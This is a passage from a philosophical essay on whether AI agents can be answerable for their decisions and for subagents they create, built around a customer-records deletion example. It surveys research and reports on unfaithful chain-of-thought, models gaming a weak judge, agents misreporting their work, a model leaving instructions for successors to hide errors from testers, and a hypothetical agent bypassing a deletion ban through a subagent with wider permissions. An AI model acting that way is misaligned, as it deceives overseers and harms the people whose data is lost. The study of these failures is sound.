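Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, credit frontier models with "considerable normative competence". They say these models can explain the major moral theories well enough to pass graduate examinations, identify the morally relevant features of new cases, and govern their behaviour by long documents that go far beyond lists of rules. They add that the framing of a case affects the models' judgments less than it affects those of typical human subjects.

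The main argument of *Artificial Persons* concerns possible future systems. For political purposes, John Rawls counted someone as a person if she had the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither capacity requires sentience, the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad. Rawls also required that people act from principles of justice, and not merely in accordance with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that this is a requirement of reliability, which doesn't depend on a conscious motive. Someone committed to the principles will keep complying with them even when it no longer suits her. Researchers could test an AI system for this, for example by simulating votes in which it is sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority.

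The company could test its creating agent in a similar way. It could vary how much longer the task would take with a narrower permission, and whether the records were a customer's only proof of purchase or dummy entries. If the agent limited deletion rights when the records mattered, even under pressure to finish quickly, it would be responding to the reasons relevant to the decision.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar concede that they don't think today's AI agents have the capacities needed for personhood, and they expect such capacities to come only from deliberate design. They also acknowledge that a system might recognise a test and behave differently during it. They cite a study by Kilov and colleagues, which found that models' moral reasoning was rated at or above human level when the morally important features of a case were clear, but below it when they were not. This matters for the customer-records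 task, because nobody tells the agent that setting permissions raises a moral question. But personhood is a much higher standard than answerability, so an agent that falls short of personhood might still be able to weigh the reasons for and against a decision.

Sekatskaya applies a lower standard, which she takes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent is weakly responsive to reasons if, in at least some other situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and would act on it. She thinks current models arguably show some such responsiveness. Developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, aims that often conflict. Someone asked for an opinion on a friend's mediocre novel can't follow a fixed rule, and models have to find similar compromises. Sekatskaya concedes that agency comes in degrees and that most publicly available models don't initiate actions.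 Full agency would also require continuity over time and a stable personality.

Much depends on what it means to recognise a reason. A thermostat would also behave differently in a warmer room, but it doesn't recognise the cold as a reason to turn on the heating. A model's flexible handling of conflicting aims makes it more plausible that the model recognises reasons, though Keshet would attribute this to statistical patterns. Sekatskaya also moves quickly from the claim that a model can track what its users want to the suggestion that it can respond to reasons of its own.

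Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that AI systems could in principle be moral agents without being conscious. But she thinks existing systems, including language models, have no mental states and therefore can't act intentionally. She also thinks they have only minimal moral competence, because they lack moral understanding and don't respond to moral reasons. She distinguishes agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who can be responsible for what they do, and thinks existing AI systems are far from being either.

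Semler concludes that delegating moral decisions to AI is wrong even when the outputs are accurate, because it replaces moral actions with mere behaviour. By her argument, if setting a subagent's permissions is a moral decision, the company was wrong to leave it to the agent, even if the agent had set them perfectly. Semler finished her thesis in January 2025, so her assessment of AI models' moral competence may not apply to later ones. But better performance wouldn't by itself refute her claim that the models have no mental states.

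### What a judgment requires

If the company's tests showed that the agent tracked the relevant reasons almost perfectly, Sekatskaya would count this as responsiveness to reasons. Keshet could accept the results and still deny that the agent had judged anything. They disagree about whether reliably tracking reasons is enough for judgment, or whether the agent must also be conscious, be committed to its conclusions or have something at stake.

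Those who require consciousness argue that without it nothing could count as a reason for the agent itself, however well the agent behaved. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that we can't verify people's motives either, and cite Kant's view that we can't be certain even of our own. This reply is only partly convincing, because people can assume that other people's minds work like theirs on the grounds that they are built alike, and those grounds don't extend to software. Still, as with regret, it isn't obvious what conscious experience adds to an assessment of how well someone weighed the reasons.

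It is more plausible that a judgment requires commitment. Suppose an agent concludes that unlimited deletion rights are too risky, then grants them to another subagent a minute later in the same circumstances, and can't see the conflict when someone points it out. Such an agent hardly has a view about the risk. This is why Keshet's example of a model that contradicts itself about promises is a serious challenge. But the company can test for this kind of commitment by showing the agent both decisions, asking it to revise one, and checking whether the revision holds in later tasks. If Keshet thinks the commitment must also be meaningful to the agent in a way that no behaviour could reveal, he needs to explain why judging requires this.

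The remaining proposal is that an agent must have something at stake. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider the objection that nothing can go well or badly for a system without feelings, any more than for a spreadsheet. They reply that some theories of welfare don't require feelings. The life of an artist who cares only about her work, and not about her own happiness, can still go better or worse by her own standards. They think the same could be true of a system with stable aims of its own.

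Even if this reply fails, an agent doesn't seem to need a stake to judge. An arbitrator with no stake in a dispute can still weigh the claims well or badly, and people generally prefer such arbitrators. An agent more plausibly needs a stake for others to hold it to its answer, as in Butlin and Viebahn's discussion of assertion.

The sceptics therefore have a stronger case that an AI agent owes no one an answer than that it made no judgment. Whether a particular agent made a judgment depends partly on evidence, and the evidence so far suggests that models respond to some reasons, and do so better when the moral issue is obvious. An agent might then be answerable for one decision about a subagent's permissions but not for another. Evidence of whether it made a judgment has to come mainly from how its decisions change with the circumstances, because a model can write a good justification for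 a choice it made on other grounds.

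## Whether an AI agent's stated reasons are the reasons it acted on

Suppose the company asks its agent why it created a subagent to clean the customer records, and the agent replies that it had a deadline to meet. The deadline may have been real, and subagents do save time, but the agent might have created one without it. An explanation is faithful if the stated reason matches what produced the decision, so even a plausible explanation can be unfaithful.

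This matters to all four positions. Shoemaker and Smith want to assess the judgment behind the decision. If the deadline played no part in that decision, someone who tells the agent that it cares too much about speed is criticising a judgment it never made. If the agent or the company owes the customers an explanation, a false one doesn't fulfil that duty, even if nobody meant to deceive them. Sceptics would treat the agent's reply as an error log, so they need to know how often the log is wrong.

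### What written reasoning leaves out

A reasoning model's written steps, known as its chain of thought, can omit things that influenced its answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for such omissions by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. If a model switched to the answer that the hint suggested, the hint had presumably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Models that had been rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

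Young repeated the experiment on twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same randomly chosen wrong answer. One hint only reordered the options. The other five added text and changed the model's answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases. In 69.7% of these cases, Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model's chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It varied greatly with the kind of hint but little with the model's size.

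| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Share that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

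The models were least likely to mention hints that resembled social pressure. The company's instructions could easily contain something similar, such as a remark that the agent used three subagents last time or that the head of data likes subagents. An agent might follow the remark but give the deadline as its reason.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice that of Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that this was because his hints were more explicit, his judge was more generous, and the model may have changed. When he used a keyword search followed by a panel of three models instead of Claude, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. It seems safe to conclude that reasoning models often leave out something that influenced them, but not to say exactly how often.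 The twelve models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better or worse.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought that never mentions a hint might still be faithful. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider an option, find a good argument for it, and choose it because of that argument. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a false explanation, but it is less convincing for Young's results, because his hints pointed to wrong answers. A model that found a convincing argument for a wrong answer probably looked for one because of the hint, and someone relying on the answer would want to know that.

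Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer that a user sees. A rough keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this to suggest that models suppress what they have recognised. That seems too strong, because the models were asked to select an option, not to explain their choice. Still, a creating agent usually sees a subagent's summary, and a manager usually sees the creating agent's final message. These are more like the final answer than the chain of thought, so they may leave out influences that the agent wrote down earlier.

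### Whether models can report how they decide

The company will often ask for an explanation after the decision. It would help if the agent could then report how much weight it gave each consideration.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could accurately report how they weigh the features of a choice. They invented 100 characters and gave each one random preferences about a particular type of choice. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a condo and gave a weight to each of five features, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices, inferred from these the weights the models had learned, and asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they were weighing each feature.

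The reported weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini (1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). Versions of the models without the training guessed the weights barely better than chance, so common sense doesn't explain the accuracy of the reports. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on examples of accurate reports, and the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters not in those examples. This second round of training also made the models better at reporting preferences they already had.

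A correlation of 0.54 means that the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the actual ones. After the extra training, they account for about 55%. Such reports give a rough idea of which features tend to influence a model's choices, but any one report could be badly wrong. The reports also describe tendencies, while the company wants an explanation of one particular decision. The models never reported weights for a choice they had just stated, because they could then have inferred the weights from the choice. The company's agent also was not given a list of five features to consider.

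Other experiments on self-knowledge have had mixed results. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It found that on simple tasks, though not on more complex ones, a model could predict its own behaviour better than another model could predict it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested models without this training, comparing their answers to questions about language with the probabilities they assigned to the wording itself. It concluded that the models' answers did not come from introspection.

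Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that researchers have been too quick to credit models with introspection. They set two conditions. The report must depend on something inside the model that an outsider couldn't work out from the input. The model must also represent its own state as a state of itself, and not merely be affected by it. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number gets too large could be very accurate without monitoring anything in this sense. (Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text.)

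Singh and colleagues re-examined several well-known results. In one kind of experiment, models learn to predict labels that researchers have computed from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers predicted the labels at least as well from the input alone. In another experiment, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a concept directly to the activations of Claude models, which sometimes detected the interference. Singh and colleagues had no access to those models, so they tested four open-weight ones and added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. The models frequently reported interference in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish it from the effect of the prompt. They may have detected something unusual without identifying what it was.

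This shows only that the case for introspection is incomplete, not that models cannot introspect. The company may also not need introspection in such a demanding sense. An agent could read its own log, infer why it probably created the subagent, and be right. People sometimes learn about their own motives in a similar way. But if the agent can only infer its reasons from the log, another program could do so equally well, and the company would have no special reason to ask the agent.

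### Training models to admit misconduct

A model might be able to report that it broke an instruction and still not do so. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to be more forthcoming. After its normal answer, a version of GPT-5 Thinking wrote a separate report that listed the instructions it should have followed, assessed whether it had followed them, and noted any doubts. A second model scored this "confession" only for honesty, and the score did not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model could admit to cheating on a task without reducing that reward.

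On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, not just those in which it broke an instruction. If it had broken instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

OpenAI also tested what happened when the judge was easy to fool. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words. Although the same weak judge scored the model's confessions, they became more accurate during training, and in the end the model admitted nearly all of these failures. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that this happened because it is easier to tell the truth about a trick than to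 make up a convincing lie. When the model didn't admit a failure, it had usually misunderstood its instructions or hadn't realised it had made a mistake. OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept.

A confession mainly reports what a model did wrong, but the company also wants to know why. The follow-up by Barak and colleagues suggests that this difference matters. In one test, the instructions said that nobody would deploy the model if it scored above 50%. The model seemed to do worse at confessing after training than before. The researchers read the confessions and found that in most of the apparent failures, the model had admitted giving wrong answers but hadn't explicitly said that it did so to stay below the threshold. They also tested whether a monitor could tell that a hint or bias had influenced an answer. In many cases, the monitor did worse with the confession than with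 the chain of thought. This didn't surprise the researchers, because the model had been trained to confess violations. An agent with similar training might readily admit that it granted unlimited deletion rights against instructions but not say why.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, found that training a model to admit small errors can also make it more honest about more serious matters. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer had been correct. They then gave it longer tasks with a secret second goal. In one, it was told to book flights for a group of visitors, to choose only American Airlines even though those flights were far more expensive, and to keep this second goal confidential.

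When the researchers questioned the original model, it always denied having a secret goal. The retrained model nearly always admitted to a secret goal when it had one, and falsely confessed in at most 1% of the runs where it had none. The F1 score, which is high only when questioning catches real cases and avoids false alarms, rose from 0 to 0.98. Follow-up questions drew out 28% to 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task. The retrained model was as capable of carrying out the goal as the original.

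The main limitation is that the secret goal was written in the model's instructions. Li and colleagues note that the model reported what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded. Repeating an instruction is much easier than identifying the reasons for a choice that no instruction required. The method would therefore be more useful if someone had secretly told the creating agent to delete records than if the agent had given too little weight to the risk.

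Developers could also make confessions unreliable by using them to train bad behaviour away. The Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that such training would favour models that hide their misbehaviour as well as honest models that behave well.

### What agents report about other agents' work

The company may also ask the creating agent what its subagents did. There is little direct evidence on how accurately agents answer this question, but several recent studies examine closely related problems.

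*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that unfaithful claims were common in the reports it sampled, and that they appeared alongside work the agents had really done. One agent reported that a new fix was "deployed and healthy", but its evidence was a healthy test result for the previous version. A subagent deleting customer records could make the same mistake by citing a successful check that it ran before the deletion. The study also points out that a report is often a later agent's only account of the work. A creating agent that trusts a false report will then pass it on in good faith.

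*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected users' accounts of delegation going wrong and counted 679 cases in which an agent misrepresented its own actions. One user found that an agent had left one of fifteen files unchanged despite reporting that it had changed it. People who post about failures aren't a representative sample of users, so the count shows that the problem occurs but not how often.

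Subagents can make an agent's work more thorough. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) ran a controlled comparison in which agents reviewed material with planted defects and were either required to use subagents or forbidden to. Agents working alone reported 49.9% of the defects. Agents with subagents reported 69.6%, covered more of the files and read further into them. But an agent could find more defects and still give an inaccurate account of which subagent had checked what.

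An accurate report about a subagent can also mislead if the creating agent asked the subagent the wrong question. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a user wanted the release year of a 2026 book called *The Night We Met*. GPT-5 told a subagent to find the release year of a song with the same title, and the subagent correctly returned 2015. A report that the subagent answered 2015 would be accurate, but the mistake was in GPT-5's instructions. In another case, the subagent guessed 1913 and the agent directing it adopted the guess as its final answer. The company should therefore compare what the user asked for, what the creating agent told the subagent to do, and what the subagent reported.

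Some agents have tried to hide their mistakes from people. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly left instructions during its training on how later versions could conceal errors or unusual behaviour from testers. Another OpenAI model couldn't find some earnings figures, so it made them up and attributed them to a legitimate source. These are individual incidents that OpenAI disclosed, so they don't show how often agents do this, but they give the company a reason not to rely on one agent's account of what another did.

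### Rerunning the decision

The company can test its agent's explanation without trusting what the agent says about itself. It can rerun the same situation many times, changing only the reason the agent gave. For example, it could run the customer-records task 100 times with the deadline in the instructions and 100 times without it, each time in a new session.

If the agent creates a subagent in 90 of 100 runs with the deadline and 20 of 100 without it, the deadline clearly makes a difference. The gap is 70 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The results also put bounds on how often individual decisions depended on the deadline. In principle, each run with the deadline can be paired with a run without it that is otherwise identical, down to the random choices of words. At least 70 of the 90 creations depended on the deadline, because only 20 of the runs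 without it led to a subagent. At most 80 did, because only 80 of the runs without it led to no subagent. If these rates are right, the chance that the original decision depended on the deadline is between 78% and 89%.

Suppose the result is 90 against 88. By the same reasoning, between 2 and 12 of the 90 creations depended on the deadline, and even the difference of 2 could easily be due to chance. The agent creates a subagent for this task almost regardless of the deadline, so "I had a deadline to meet" looks like a rationalisation.

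That conclusion could still be wrong if the agent had two reasons, either of which was enough on its own. It might create a subagent whenever a job has a deadline or has more than a few thousand records. Removing the deadline from a job with 40,000 records would then change almost nothing, although the deadline was a real reason. To check, the company could repeat the test with only 400 records. If the agent then created a subagent in 85 runs with the deadline and 10 without it, its explanation would be incomplete rather than false.

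Even with a result of 90 against 20, the agent might be reacting to the word "deadline" rather than to the shortage of time. The company could test this by setting a deadline a year away, or by describing the urgency in other words. The agent might also have given the right reason by luck, because people often blame deadlines. To check for this, the company should ask for an explanation after every run, including the 20 in which the agent created a subagent without a deadline. If the agent mentions a deadline in those 20 runs too, its explanations don't reliably match its reasons.

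Neither result would show whether creating the subagent was a good decision or whether the agent makes judgments at all. The company would need a separate test to find out why the agent granted unlimited deletion rights instead of letting the subagent mark records for review.

Reruns also need a precise record of the agent's inputs and a model that is still available. The agent might behave differently if it recognised the test. Investigators often have only the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reported on an incident at Hugging Face involving OpenAI's agents. They inferred the agents' motives from transcripts, written reasoning and messages, some of which the agents had altered.

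### Human rationalisation and Smith's reply

People give unfaithful explanations too. Singh and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by Nisbett and Wilson for the finding that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour. In 2001, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that quick intuitions cause most moral judgments, and that people reason about them afterwards if they need to. The reasons they give are often rationalisations. If rationalising a judgment meant that a person had not made one, people would be answerable for very little.

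Shoemaker thinks that some attitudes don't rest on judgments about reasons at all, and Haidt's findings might seem to show that there are many of these. Shoemaker and an editor suggested to Smith that Haidt's work supported Shoemaker's side. In her reply to Shoemaker, Smith answers that Haidt denies only that most moral judgments come from conscious, effortful reasoning. He allows that a spontaneous reaction may contain an evaluation the person isn't aware of, so someone who explains a reaction poorly may still have made a judgment. Smith adds that no convincing experimental evidence yet settles whether such reactions embody judgments.

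She gives the example of someone who sincerely believes in equality but finds herself treating an applicant's race as a reason not to hire him. This person might well tell others, and believe, that she turned him down for lack of experience. It would still make sense to demand that she justify her reaction to his race, because what she sincerely says she believes doesn't settle what she treats as a reason.

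Part of this reply also applies to AI. If the reruns came out at 90 against 88, the company would know that the agent's explanation was probably wrong, but the agent could still have made a judgment. It might have created the subagent because the task was large, and it could be answerable for that judgment despite never mentioning it.

But Smith was writing about people, who undoubtedly make some evaluative judgments, and the dispute was whether their quick reactions are among them. It is disputed whether an AI agent makes any such judgments at all. Her reply defeats the argument that an agent with unfaithful explanations cannot be answerable, but it gives no reason to think that the agent is answerable. Rerunning the agent can supply some evidence that it is. This gives the company an advantage over anyone who questions a person, because nobody can repeat Anna's evening 200 times without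 the film to see whether she would still have left late.

Smith's reply is less helpful to those who think answerability is a duty to explain. Customers who receive an invented reason haven't received the explanation they are owed, even if the decision was based on a real judgment. The same is true when a person rationalises. The company could do better by telling the customers what its reruns had shown, including that the reason its agent gave was probably not the real one.

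## Answering for creating an agent and answering for what it does

An agent that starts a subagent makes several decisions, and a company can rerun only one of them at a time. In the customer-records example, the creating agent decided to delegate, wrote instructions and set permissions before the subagent deleted 1,200 valid records. The creating agent could also have checked the results. Whether it has to answer for the deletion, as well as for its own choices, depends on how far the deletion reflected its judgment.

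### Five questions about one deletion

The company might first ask why the agent started a subagent instead of doing the work itself. The agent could have gone through the records one by one, or written a script for the exact duplicates. It might reply that several subagents would finish sooner, or that 40,000 records would not fit into its own context, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. Other people can assess these reasons. If an employee had ordered the agent to use subagents, the company should ask the employee instead.

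An agent can have good reason to delegate a task and still describe it badly, so whether its instructions were adequate is a separate question. The creating agent could have explained what counted as a duplicate, given examples of hard cases, or told the subagent to stop and report when it was unsure.

Permissions need a separate question because they can differ from the instructions. An agent may tell a subagent to mark records but leave it able to delete them. The permissions determine how much damage the subagent can do if it misreads or ignores its instructions.

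The company can also ask why the agent accepted the result. Suppose the agent had checked a random sample of 500 records and found 35 surplus copies, or 7%. It should then have expected about 2,800 surplus copies in the whole database, or between roughly 1,900 and 3,700 allowing for sampling error. If the subagent reported 4,000 deletions, comparing that number with the estimate would have shown that something was probably wrong. By then the agent could only have restored a backup. To prevent the loss, it needed to make the subagent work on a copy of the database.

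All four of these choices can reflect the creating agent's judgment in Shoemaker's sense. In each case the agent had an alternative and, if it has normative competence, could see the reasons for that alternative. But the choices don't always reflect its judgment, because a default setting or the harness may have determined them.

The remaining question is why the subagent deleted Jane Smith's record instead of keeping it. The creating agent never compared those two options, and it may never have seen the record. Only the subagent could have had a reason for choosing one over the other.

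### The deletion under different descriptions

Someone who switches on a light may wake a guest without knowing it. She did both with one movement of her finger, but it makes sense to ask only why she switched on the light. Suppose an AI agent creates another agent, which deletes Jane Smith's record. The creating agent could describe this as "the deletion of a record that matched my rule" or "the deletion I made possible". It may have had reasons that bear on the deletion under these descriptions, even though it had none concerning Jane Smith.

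The description "the deletion I made possible" is too broad on its own, because it also fits the engineer who installed the database and the electricity company. The creating agent is answerable under this description because it chose the subagent's rights and could have foreseen that unlimited rights might cause the company to lose valid records.

The agent's answer, however, would be the same as its answer about the permissions. The loss makes the question more urgent but doesn't add another of the agent's judgments to assess. Granting the subagent unlimited rights would have been just as careless if it had happened to delete only true duplicates. A company that wants to know how well its agent judges should therefore ask about permissions even when nothing has gone wrong.

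### Three versions of the deletion

The connection between the creating agent's judgment and the deletion depends on what the subagent did. In each of the following versions, the subagent has unlimited deletion rights and 1,200 valid records are deleted.

The subagent may have followed its instructions. The creating agent told it to delete the older of any two records with the same surname, first initial and address, so it deleted the record of Jane Smith, who lives with her brother John.

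The subagent may instead have misjudged an unclear case. The creating agent told it to delete duplicates but didn't say what counted as a duplicate, and the subagent concluded that "J. Smith" and "John Smith" at one address were the same customer.

The subagent may instead have disobeyed. The creating agent told it to mark suspected duplicates and delete nothing, but it deleted them anyway to finish sooner.

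The table shows who would answer for what under each of the four positions. Every row except the sceptics' assumes that the creating agent can weigh reasons and have duties.

| Position | The subagent followed its instructions | The subagent misjudged an unclear case | The subagent disobeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent can be answerable without being open to blame | The creating agent answers for the deletion, because it chose the rule | It answers for leaving the case open and for the rights, but not for the misjudgment | It answers for the rights, but not for the disobedience |
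| Whatever is answerable is open to blame | The same, and it is open to blame if the rule was careless | The same, and it is open to blame if leaving the case open was careless | The same, and it is open to blame for granting rights the task didn't need |
| Answerability is a duty to explain | It owes the customers an account of the deletion | It owes them an account of the deletion | It owes them an account of the deletion, even though it forbade it |
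| AI agents cannot answer for anything | The company answers for letting software write the rule | The company answers for letting software settle unclear cases | The company answers for relying on an instruction instead of a technical limit |

When the subagent followed its instructions, each wrongful deletion applied the creating agent's judgment that a surname, an initial and an address are enough to identify a customer. The creating agent may not have considered that siblings can share all three, which would be a flaw in that judgment. When the case was unclear, the creating agent made no judgment about whether the two Smiths were one person and left the decision to the subagent. That would be hard to defend if the creating agent had already come across such pairs and knew there would be more.

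The disobedient subagent's act is the furthest from the creating agent's judgment, since the creating agent had decided that nothing should be deleted. But the creating agent's choice of permissions is harder to defend here than in the other versions, because a subagent told only to mark records does not need permission to delete them.

Smith could agree with all of this and add that a careless choice opens the creating agent to moral criticism and resentment. She could hold it responsible even if it never noticed that the instructions were unclear, provided that this failure reflected how little the customers mattered to it.

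If answerability is a duty to explain, the creating agent is answerable in all three versions, because the duty doesn't depend on whose judgment the deletion reflected. An agent that had forbidden the deletion would have a better answer to give, but it would still owe one.

Sceptics always direct the question to people, but the question changes with the case. The case in which the agent disobeys is the most awkward for the company, because it could have switched off the deletion tool but instead relied on one program to follow an instruction that another program had written.

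### When the created agent is a successor

In the variant with a successor, the creating agent has to do most of its checking before the handover. If the successor marks siblings at one address as duplicates because its training examples did, it has done what it was trained to do. If the examples included no such pairs, it has misjudged an unclear case.

Disobedience is much harder to identify. A maker might want its successor to ask before deleting anything, but score it during training on how many duplicates it removes. A successor that then deletes without asking has learned what its maker rewarded. The verdicts for following instructions fit this case better than those for disobedience, and saying that it never told the successor to do this would be a poor answer from the maker.

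The maker may also have stopped running by the time anyone asks it to answer for the agent it made. *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) argues that someone can be morally responsible for an action without having performed it, so we would be responsible for most, if not all, of our past actions even if each agent lasted only a few seconds. By similar reasoning, a later session of the maker's model might be responsible for the training even if it isn't the same agent as the session that did it. But a person's successive moments share a body and usually a memory, whereas a new session may know of the old one only from a log. The argument suggests that responsibility doesn't require being the same agent, but it doesn't show that running the same model is enough.

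### Two agents on one model

A creating agent and its subagent may also run on the same model and differ only in their instructions, their tools and what each has read. One might think that the model has copied itself, and that whatever the copy does is the model's own act. Shoemaker doesn't discuss such cases, but his theory suggests different conclusions about attributability and answerability.

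If a model has the lasting cares and commitments that attributability requires, they presumably come from its training, so the creating agent and the subagent both have them. For example, a model might care more about finishing a task than about avoiding losses. The creating agent's generous permissions and the subagent's hasty deletions could both express that trait. Each agent would then be responsible, in the attributability sense, for what it had done.

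Attributing the deletions to the creating agent as well takes a further step. Identical twins may be equally rash, but we don't hold one responsible for the other's gambling debts. The step is easier for someone who thinks the real agent is the model and the two sessions are two things it is doing at once.

Answerability attaches to particular judgments, and each agent makes its own judgments from the information it has. The creating agent had read the company's request and was deciding how much power to hand over. The subagent had read only its instructions and was deciding whether two records described the same customer. One agent could have judged well and the other badly. Even if the model counts as a single agent, it made two judgments, and its reasons for one wouldn't justify the other.

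The company could show the creating agent the subagent's instructions and the disputed records in 100 new sessions. If the creating agent deleted valid records in 95 of them, the two agents would clearly share a disposition. But that wouldn't make the creating agent answerable for the original deletions, just as a colleague who admits "I would have done the same" isn't answerable for what someone else did. The result would matter more to whether the creating agent is answerable for how it wrote the instructions, because an agent that can predict how a copy of itself will read a vague phrase has less excuse for using one.

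### Whether anyone can answer for another's act

Many philosophers think nobody can be responsible for what another person freely does, but they can accept that people are responsible for their own contributions to it. As John Gardner put it, "my actions include my actions of contributing to your actions".

In *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, Blomberg argues that one person can be fully blameworthy for a killing that another freely commits. In his main example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered Omar's beloved, knowing there is an 80% chance that Omar will kill Mouzone as a result. Omar freely decides to do it and succeeds. Blomberg compares this with a case in which Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, again with an 80% chance of success. In both cases, Stringer directly controls only a small movement, of his mouth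 or his finger, and intends it to cause a death, which it does in the way he foresaw. Blomberg concludes that Stringer is fully blameworthy for both killings. Stringer doesn't need to have authorised Omar to act for him, directed him or deceived him.

Blomberg writes about the kind of responsibility that makes anger fitting, so his conclusion doesn't automatically extend to answerability. But Stringer had his own reasons for wanting Mouzone dead, and it makes sense to ask him for them. He couldn't be expected to explain why Omar chose revenge over going to the police.

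An AI agent could be in Stringer's position. A company might forbid its agent to delete records, and the agent might get round this by starting a subagent with wider permissions, knowing that the subagent will probably delete them. The deletion would carry out the creating agent's judgment that the records should go. We could fairly ask the creating agent why it wanted them deleted, even though the subagent ran the command.

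The creating agent in the customer-records example had no such aim. Blomberg thinks people can plausibly be responsible for wrongs they recklessly or negligently bring others to commit, though they are less than fully blameworthy. But his argument concerns intended acts, so it gives little support for treating a careless grant of permissions the same way.

### Parents, employers and commanders

People often answer for others without having done anything wrong. In *Moral Entanglement*, Goetze (2021) describes a father, Alex, whose teenage daughter commits an armed robbery. Alex neither encouraged her nor raised her badly. Goetze thinks that Alex isn't at fault but should still apologise to the victims and try to help them, and that something is wrong if he reacts exactly as a stranger would.

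Philosophers disagree about where such obligations come from. *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011), by David Enoch, distinguishes being responsible from taking responsibility. As Goetze explains Enoch's view, Alex isn't yet responsible but has a duty to make himself responsible. Kiener similarly thinks people can make themselves answerable by declaring that they are. Goetze thinks Enoch's view adds an unnecessary step, because if Alex does nothing, we criticise him for not helping the victims, not for failing to take on an obligation to help them.

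How much someone owes for what another did depends on how closely her identity and actions connect her with it, which Goetze calls moral entanglement. If Alex had told his daughter to commit the robbery, he would share the blame. An emigrant who has lost nearly all ties to her country might owe nothing for its wars.

The creating agent resembles a parent because the subagent wouldn't exist without it. A successor is even more like a child, since its maker shapes its dispositions and it then works independently. But parents' obligations come largely from the place parenthood has in their lives. Telech's *Relation-Regret and Associative Luck* describes the guilt-like regret of parents whose children have carried out school shootings, and bases it on the parents' identification with their children. *Feeling Responsible* describes a similar regret in people who have a social tie to a wrongdoer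 but aren't themselves responsible. There is little reason to think that having started a subagent is part of an AI agent's identity in this way. The creating agent is connected to the deletion through its own choices, so the connection is strong if the subagent followed the creating agent's rule and much weaker if the subagent disobeyed.

Employers are in some ways a closer comparison, because they give instructions, provide tools and check work, as the creating agent does. The law often makes them pay for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, even if the employers were careful. A common justification is that employers profit from the work and can insure against the harm. The creating agent has no profits or money, but the company has both. The agent is therefore more like a supervisor, who may have to explain her instructions to the firm while the firm compensates the customers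 who were harmed.

A military commander gives orders, arms her subordinates and can often call them off. International law can hold her responsible for their crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. She then answers for her own failure to act, much as the creating agent would answer for not checking the subagent's work. But a commander has accepted a post with known duties, while it is unclear whether the powers the harness gave the creating agent came with any duties.

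### Harm without fault

Williams's blameless lorry driver differs from parents, employers and commanders because nobody else acted for him. According to Telech, Williams expected the driver to want to make amends personally and to feel a regret that no bystander could, because he can think "I killed him". Williams thought this regret was appropriate as well as natural. A sceptic could reply that the driver feels it only because he can't be sure he was careful enough, but Williams thought it would remain even after other people had reassured him.

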